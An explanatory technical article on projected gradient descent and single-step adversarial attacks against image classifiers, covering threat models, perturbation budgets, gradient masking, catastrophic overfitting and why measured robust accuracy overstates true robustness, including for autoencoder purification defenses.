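# Projected gradient descent attacks and reconstruction-based defenses: does autoencoder preprocessing keep accuracy as the perturbation budget grows?

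## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what is the attacker allowed to know and change?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classification, where an attacker alters pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same picture, but a network that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for finding such changes, works in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit, the perturbation budget ε.

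Reconstruction-based defenses, also called adversarial purification, put a second network in front of the classifier. This network is often an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, ideally without the perturbation. Whether the classifier stays accurate as ε grows depends a great deal on what the attacker in a given study can know and change.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

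A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. It returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A loss function uses the scores and the true label to measure how wrong the answer is, as a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. This is 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

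During training, a computer works out how the loss would change with each of the network's internal weights (this list of slopes is the gradient) and nudges the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker freezes the weights and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The result has one entry per pixel value. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and its size shows how fast. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

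maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where L is the loss, θ the frozen weights, x the image, y its true label, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations the rules allow. PGD is one way of searching for the maximum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, is a cheaper one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a change too small to notice can affect a model's output. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The model's score is w·x, and a perturbation η shifts it by w·η. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score shifts by εmn.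 This shift grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

For example, suppose every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker can change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst perturbation shifts the score by about 2.5 for a 28×28 grey image, which has 784 values, and by about 9.6 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072. Random noise of the same size per value would typically shift the colour image's score by only about 0.17, because it mostly cancels out.

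Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model (logistic regression) that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Deep networks are not linear, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that they behave linearly near a given image. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss often looks close to linear when ε is small, but that a one-step attack becomes unreliable when ε is large.

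### Norms, budgets and scales

To say that a perturbation is "small" one needs a measure of size, called a norm. Two are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A budget of ε in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). A budget in this norm lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

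Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Most of the experiments on PGD and autoencoders use ℓ∞, so ε means an ℓ∞ budget unless stated otherwise.

Four image collections recur in this literature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) introduced a set of clothing images as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, with the same image size and training/test split.

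| Dataset | Contents | Customary ℓ∞ budget, pixels from 0 to 1 | Same budget, pixels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28×28 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 grey images of clothing in ten categories, 28×28 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 25.5 to 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32×32 | 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 categories | 0.016 | 4 |

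The MNIST figure comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested with it. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, which also sets an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST has no equally settled value. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), for instance, uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

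The last two columns of the table matter because authors use both scales. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, attack MNIST with budgets of 20 and 80 on the 0-to-255 scale. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Robust Image Classification*, normalize pixels to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by 255 converts the budgets of 20 and 80 to 0.078 and 0.314 on that scale. The larger one is therefore almost the customary MNIST budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. A few papers use neither scale. The well-known ImageNet example of Goodfellow and colleagues has an ε of 0.007, which is one brightness step after the target network rescales the image. One step on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.004.

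The usual budgets differ so much between datasets because a budget is only meaningful if the perturbed image keeps its true label. Croce and colleagues choose thresholds on this basis. MNIST tolerates a large ε because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and a person can still read the digit through heavy grey noise. But at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which erases the image, and Mądry and colleagues point out that any classifier fails beyond this level. Some autoencoder studies still exceed this limit. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) reports undefended accuracy at budgets up to 1.50, notes that large values corrupt the label, and uses 0.60 for its own workflow, which is still above the limit if pixels run from 0 to 1. High accuracy at such a budget would be a sign of a weak attack, since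 no defense can recover a digit from a uniformly grey image.

A norm budget is also a narrow model of real attacks, because real attackers don't have to stay within it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### What the attacker knows

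A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most of this literature, the attacker wants to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), and the budget limits how much they can change the image. A defended system has two parts, a reconstruction model r and a classifier g, and its answer to an image x is g(r(x)). The attacker may know both parts, one or neither.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defenses. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can train a substitute network on those outputs and use it to compute perturbations, which may transfer, meaning they also fool the real system. In *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), the black-box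 attacker started with 150 real images.

Many evaluations of reconstruction defenses use an attacker who fits neither description. In an oblivious attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier g and computes the perturbation on g alone. The evaluator then tests the perturbed input on the defended classifier g(r(x)). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls this setting "zero-knowledge", *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls it "preprocessor-blind", and *Keep It Real* (2025) calls it one form of "black-box".

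An end-to-end attack treats r and g as one network and takes the gradient through both. It is the most direct kind of adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. Running PGD end to end is the obvious choice against an ordinary autoencoder, but if the reconstruction is random or includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker has to design a less direct attack.

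Carlini and colleagues call success against an oblivious attacker, one who is unaware of the defense, "an absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions. Keeping the weights of one fixed autoencoder secret is harder to justify, because replacing them means training another autoencoder.

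Whether the attacker knows about the defense can make a large difference. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple input-cleaning defenses on web-shop pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression as the defense, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. The sample was only 60 pages, but the uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

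The term "gray-box" is the most confusing, because papers on this kind of defense use it in two incompatible ways. In *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), an early and influential autoencoder defense, the gray-box attacker knows that the defense exists, how its networks are built and what data they were trained on, and lacks only their trained parameters. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), the gray-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters but is unaware of any defense. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), which also tests an autoencoder, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* use the second meaning.

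The second sense is the same as the oblivious attack. MagNet's gray-box attacker is considerably stronger, since someone with that knowledge could train a similar autoencoder and attack the classifier through the copy. The gray-box attacker in *Keep It Real* can run the defense forward but cannot take gradients through it. NIST uses gray-box for everything between black-box and white-box, which is accurate but does not help in reading a results table. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found their threat models hard to compare for similar reasons. Checking which network supplied the gradients is usually safer than relying on the label.

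### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy strictly, as the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size. The problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack, which proposes a perturbation for each image, and count how many images the classifier still gets right.

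An image that survives every allowed perturbation also survives the one that the attack found. The reverse does not hold, so

accuracy under the worst perturbation ≤ accuracy under the named attack.

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) points out that when an attack fails, a different one might still have fooled the model on the same image. Careful evaluations therefore run several attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives them all. If two attacks each fool 30 images out of 100, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the combined figure is 40% if they fool entirely different images. Certification, a separate technique, gives lower bounds on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the true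 value.

Measured accuracy can exceed true accuracy by 60 percentage points or more. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defense, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 under a one-step attack. At that budget the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) examines a defense closer to autoencoder preprocessing, a denoising network placed before an ImageNet classifier. The original evaluation, standardized to ε = 2/255, gave 75% accuracy, and the paper's stronger attack reduced it to 0% at the same budget.

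True robust accuracy can never rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.3. If measured accuracy rises with ε, the attack must have missed perturbations it could have used. If measured accuracy stays flat, the defense may be working or the attack may be failing, and we can't tell which from the accuracy curve alone.

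## How does PGD work, and why does it usually beat a single-step attack?

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and then moves every pixel by the full ε. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. At the same ε, PGD usually reaches a higher loss, so the robust accuracy it measures is lower and closer to the true value. PGD also needs tens to thousands of times as many gradient computations.

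### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear around the image x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ.

The gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights, so the attack moves every pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The single-step attack ignores the size of the gradient entries, so it changes a pixel that barely affects the loss as much as one that affects it strongly. It takes one run of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training.

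Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended this to the basic iterative method, which takes several steps of a smaller size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from the original, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the budget. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" uses a step size α of one brightness level and sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

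PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. The name comes from optimization, where "projection" means returning to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ budget, that is the same thing as clipping. "Descent" is a little confusing, because the attack climbs the loss (it descends on minus the loss). A full attack on one image goes like this:

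1. Draw a random perturbation δ, with each value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to δ.
4. Project: clip each value of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel of x + δ to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.
6. Restart from a new random δ, R runs in all, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

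Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe FGSM as the special case of PGD that takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. They explain that the update uses the gradient's sign because the sign vector is the direction of steepest ascent when the limit applies to each pixel separately. With an ℓ2 limit, the steepest direction is that of the gradient itself.

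FGSM needs one gradient per image, while PGD with K steps and R restarts needs K × R. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) test their CIFAR-10 models with 50 steps and 10 restarts, or 500 gradients per image. Mądry and colleagues' most compute-intensive MNIST attack uses 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image and 20 million for the 10,000 test images. An evaluator can run the restarts in parallel, but must run the steps within each restart in order.

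The step size α and the number of steps K also have to fit the budget. Starting from the clean image, the attack can reach the edge of the budget only if K × α is at least ε. From a random start, it may need to cross from one edge to the other, a distance of 2ε. A PGD attack with too few steps or too small an α can't use the whole budget, and raising ε without changing them leaves more of it unused.

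### A worked example with two pixels

Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, let ε = 1, and let the loss be

L(a, b) = a + 0.1b − 2ab.

The clean input is (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The gradient is (1 − 2b, 0.1 − 2a), which is (1, 0.1) at the clean input. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The loss there is 1 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.9, which is lower than the loss on the clean input. The term −2ab causes the failure. Its gradient is zero at (0, 0), so it doesn't affect FGSM's step, but at (1, 1) it outweighs the other terms.

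PGD with α = 0.25, starting from the same clean input to keep the comparison simple, goes the right way after one step:

| Step | Position (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.15 | (0.5, −0.4) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −0.9) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.1 | (1.5, −1.4) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.95 | (2, −1.9) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.425 | (2.5, −1.9) |
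| 6 | (1, −1) | 2.9 | (3, −1.9) |

PGD's first step goes in the same direction as FGSM's but is shorter. At (0.25, 0.25) the second gradient entry has turned negative, so b starts to fall while a keeps rising. From step 5 onwards, each update would push a to 1.25, and the projection returns it to 1. The final loss of 2.9 is the highest in the square, because the loss is linear in each variable separately, which puts its maximum at a corner, and the other three corners give −0.9, 1.1 and −3.1.

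PGD can still miss the best corner. From (−0.5, 0.75) the gradient is (−0.5, 1.1), and the attack moves to (−0.75, 1) and then to (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.1. It stays there because every small move back into the square lowers the loss. With very small steps, all starting points with b − a above 0.45 end up at this corner. They make up about 30% of the square, so one random start has about a 30% chance of missing the best corner, while five independent starts all miss it about once in 400 attempts.

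### Why the gap tends to widen with the budget

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that FGSM always finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant within the perturbation budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is enough that no gradient entry changes sign. In logistic regression, the gradient entries vary in size but never change sign, so FGSM finds the exact worst case.

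Deep networks offer no such guarantee. When the loss is smooth, the gain that FGSM expects grows in proportion to ε, while the leading error in its linear approximation grows with ε². Doubling the budget doubles the expected gain and roughly quadruples the error. In the two-pixel example FGSM expects a gain of 1.1ε, and the neglected term takes away 2ε²:

| ε | Loss where FGSM lands, (ε, ε) | Highest loss in the budget |
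|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 2.9 |

Up to ε = 0.05, no gradient entry changes sign, and FGSM is optimal. Beyond ε = 0.275, the loss FGSM achieves falls as the budget grows, so anyone who measured only FGSM would wrongly conclude that a larger budget makes the model safer.

How soon this happens depends on the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations at ε = 8/255. For about the first 23 passes through the data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the extra steps added almost nothing. By contrast, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested a single-step attack on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier. The attack, a variant of FGSM that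 moves towards the class the network considers least likely, achieved on average only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found.

The gap also stops widening at large budgets. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM cut accuracy by half at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε = 32 and fell almost to zero by 128, where the noise hides the object from people as well. The basic iterative method produced better adversarial images than FGSM below ε = 48 but did not improve beyond that. The customary ImageNet budget is 4, so the iterative attack was better at the budgets that matter.

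More steps do not help much if the attack optimizes a poor objective. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran two iterative attacks on an undefended Inception v3 with 78.3% clean accuracy. At ε = 16/255, accuracy fell to 25.9% under the basic iterative method, which aims only to raise the loss on the true class, and to 0.7% under an iterative attack that targets the least likely class.

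*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial perturbations to networks being too linear, but there is some evidence against this. Most image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That may be too strong, since a line can cross many boundaries without its slope changing much, and the ratio of 1.05 above suggests that the slope changes little on some networks. But the finding does mean that FGSM relies on a linear approximation in a direction where the approximation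 is worse than average.

### How close does PGD come to the worst perturbation?

Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defense as two halves of one problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The average runs over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem for each image, and the defender chooses the weights θ so that even the attacker's best result has a low loss. If the defender could make this average nearly zero, no allowed perturbation would work. This helps in practice only if somebody can solve the inner problem, but a network's loss can have many local maxima like the corner (−1, 1) in the example.

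To see how much this matters, they took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image, until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In every case the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and their directions were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between endpoints, the loss dipped and rose again, so PGD had found many separate peaks with almost the same loss.

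Some of these perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM could not have found them. Likewise, the corner (−1, 1) has an inner product of −0.9 with the starting gradient (1, 0.1), but its loss is 1.1, far above the −0.9 that FGSM obtains. Mądry and colleagues also observed that the correlation between successful perturbations and the initial gradient weakened as the perturbations grew, which fits the widening gap between the attacks.

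From this they conjectured that PGD is in effect the strongest first-order attack, meaning that no attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima. They compare the idea with cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power. The evidence is suggestive but narrow, since it covers ten images and networks without preprocessing, and they accept that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The two-pixel example, with peaks at 2.9 and 1.1, shows that the peaks need not be equally high. The conjecture also depends on the gradients being informative, which some defenses prevent.

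Their accuracy figures for adversarially trained networks show what the extra computation achieves. The attacker has full access to the network in every row:

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 (0-to-1 scale) | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
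| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (0-to-255 scale) | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the strongest PGD attack raises the error rate to 10.7%, from 4.4% with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points more than FGSM does. Longer runs may do better partly because they can move farther. The MNIST attack uses a step size of α = 0.01, so 40 steps can cover up to 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 from one edge of the budget to the other, while 100 steps can cover up to 1.0.

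The choice of attack matters much less for an undefended network. FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could lower it only a little further. The difference between the attacks shows up in networks that seem robust, which are the ones a study of defenses examines.

Mądry and colleagues tested the conjecture by replacing the usual loss with one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for their own attack. Accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST with 40 steps and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 with 30 steps, so the attack did not beat PGD on the usual loss on either dataset. This supports the conjecture a little, although the attack still used PGD to maximize the loss.

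Exact verification, which is possible for very small networks, provides a more independent check. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST classifiers, one on PGD perturbations and one on single-step perturbations, and used mixed-integer programming to calculate their true robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. The first network's accuracy was 97.66% under PGD, and its true robust accuracy was 96.7%. For the second, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%. PGD therefore missed a harmful perturbation for about one image in a hundred. They could not repeat the calculation at ε = 0.3, the budget MNIST studies normally use, because the problem became too large to solve, so we don't know whether PGD is as accurate there.

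Theory supports part of this picture. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that, with high probability, projected gradient ascent with a small step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in order 1/η² steps. They showed that the gradient does not vanish inside the budget, so the attack keeps making progress until it reaches the boundary. The boundary has no saddle points (places that are a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another) where the attack could get stuck. They also found that as the inputs and the budget shrink together, the local maxima get closer to each other, which may partly explain why the maxima have such similar losses.

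However, the theorem's conditions are far from practice. It assumes a two-layer network with random, untrained weights, a squared loss and a small ℓ2 budget. For inputs with d values, the hidden layer's width must be at least of order d^2.5, which is about 500 million units for a CIFAR-10 image, up to a constant factor. The theorem also guarantees only that PGD finds a local maximum quickly, not that this maximum is a good one.

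Haldar and Song present PGD as an approximation to the best possible attack. They imagine a point that moves continuously uphill, slides along the boundary once it gets there, and receives a small push away from any saddle point. Sign-based PGD follows a version of this path in discrete steps. They state a theorem that the endpoint is the best attack of the given size, but in the proof they check only conditions that a local maximum can also satisfy. Such a path would stop at (−1, 1) if it started nearby, even though that point is not the best attack. It seems safer to read the theorem as a statement about local maxima, which means restarts are still necessary.

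### Why networks trained on FGSM examples fail against PGD

In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed images generated afresh at each update. PGD takes K steps per image, which makes training roughly K times slower. FGSM is faster, but a network trained with it can resist single-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on single-step perturbations aimed at the least likely class. At ε = 16/255, it kept 73.9% accuracy under the same single-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version, barely above the 0.7% of a network without adversarial training.

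One cause they identified is label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a single signed step is such a regular pattern that a network can learn to recognize it and read the label back out of it. They trained a network on FGSM images and found that it was more accurate under attack than on clean images:

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
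|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, which uses the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Single step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Accuracy in the first row rises as ε grows from 2 to 8, which true robust accuracy can never do. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because the output of many steps is harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM on the true label, and suggest using the label the network predicts instead. An autoencoder trained to clean FGSM images could in principle learn the same shortcut, since the perturbation contains the same information about the label.

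The use of the true label may not fully explain this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the attack did not use true labels, and suggests that single-step training can make the gradients at the clean and perturbed images negatively correlated. A full step along the sign of the clean-image gradient may then lower the loss, as it does in the two-pixel example. Label leaking also can't explain the fall from 73.9% to 1.5%, because that network had trained on an attack that did not use the true label.

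Tramèr and colleagues offer a broader explanation, gradient masking. Training against a single-step attack minimizes the network's loss at the one point the attack produces. The network can reach a low loss there by resisting all perturbations in the budget, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the single step doesn't raise the loss much. The second solution is much easier to reach, but it doesn't protect the network from other perturbations in the budget.

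They found several signs of it in the same kind of single-step-trained Inception v3. A single step obtained 7% of the achievable loss, down from 19% in the ordinary network. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flat, but the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions.

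Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this with a small change to the attack. They first moved each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, to leave the region around the image where the loss surface bends, and then took a gradient-sign step of ε/2. At ε = 16/256 this raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the clean image. On the ordinary network the two-step attack was stronger, as expected. Perturbations computed on other, undefended networks also fooled the trained network more often than single-step perturbations computed on the trained network itself.

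An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on the randomized attack was over 90% accurate against that attack but only 18.0% accurate against 20-step PGD.

Wong and colleagues later showed that the failure often happens suddenly, and named it catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on FGSM gains some real robustness at first, and then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse at around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone tracking only that figure would have thought the network had become more robust. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same sequence in terms of the loss, which FGSM and PGD raise by similar amounts early in training. Later,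 the loss curves sharply near the data points and only PGD still works.

Small changes to the training attack can make the difference between failure and success. These are the results of Wong and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, measured with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
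| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps because it trains the network on perturbations from throughout the budget, whereas FGSM produces only perturbations at the budget's corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety in the perturbations can't be the main problem.

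Their explanation is that a random start followed by clipping reduces the average perturbation from 8/255 to about 7/255 per pixel, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6% with the random start (both with early stopping). The explanation also implies that the random start should fail once the budget is large enough. With the recommended step size, the random start raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again.

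Longer training has a similar effect. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but does not prevent it. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without a random start produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. The two accounts are compatible, since in both, training succeeds only while the attack keeps finding perturbations that raise the loss.

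A network trained with single-step attacks can still withstand PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the single-step network of Wong and colleagues kept 88.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.90% for the PGD-trained one. They conclude that a rough attack can be good enough for training, provided the tests use many steps and several restarts. During training, they also check accuracy under PGD on a small batch of images to detect a collapse as soon as it happens.

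## When does PGD miss perturbations that exist?

PGD misses a harmful perturbation when the gradient does not lead to it, or when the attack stops before reaching it. Measured robust accuracy is then too high. Uesato and colleagues call the size of this error obscurity. The true adversarial risk L is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, averaged over the data, and the measured risk L̂ is the average loss under the perturbations that a particular attack f finds:

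obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the measured accuracy minus the true accuracy. A network with a measured accuracy of 75% and a true accuracy of 10% has an obscurity of 65 percentage points. The value depends on the attack as well as the network. Computing it exactly requires the true risk, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound.

### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

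PGD can't use the whole budget if its steps are too few or too small. With 10 steps of 0.01 from the clean image, for example, it can move each pixel by at most 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. If an evaluator raises ε from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3 without changing the steps, the attack produces the same perturbation each time, and the accuracy curve is exactly flat. A random start makes this harder to notice. The attack still moves each pixel by at most 0.1 from its starting point, so at larger budgets most of the perturbation is random noise.

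Carlini and colleagues note that an attack needs more steps when ε is larger or the step size is smaller. At ε = 8/255, with steps of one brightness level, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. They recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't improve further.

However, doubling does not reveal a badly chosen step size. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the loss is a + 0.1b − 2ab and ε is 1. With a step size of 2, PGD moves from the clean input to (1, 1), where both gradient entries are negative, then to (−1, −1), where both are positive, and then back to (1, 1). It alternates between losses of −0.9 and −3.1 forever, although the best corner has a loss of 2.9.

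Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw a milder version of this on real networks. With a fixed step size, the loss tended to level off below the best achievable value, whichever step size they chose. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it goes:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole budget.
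2. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
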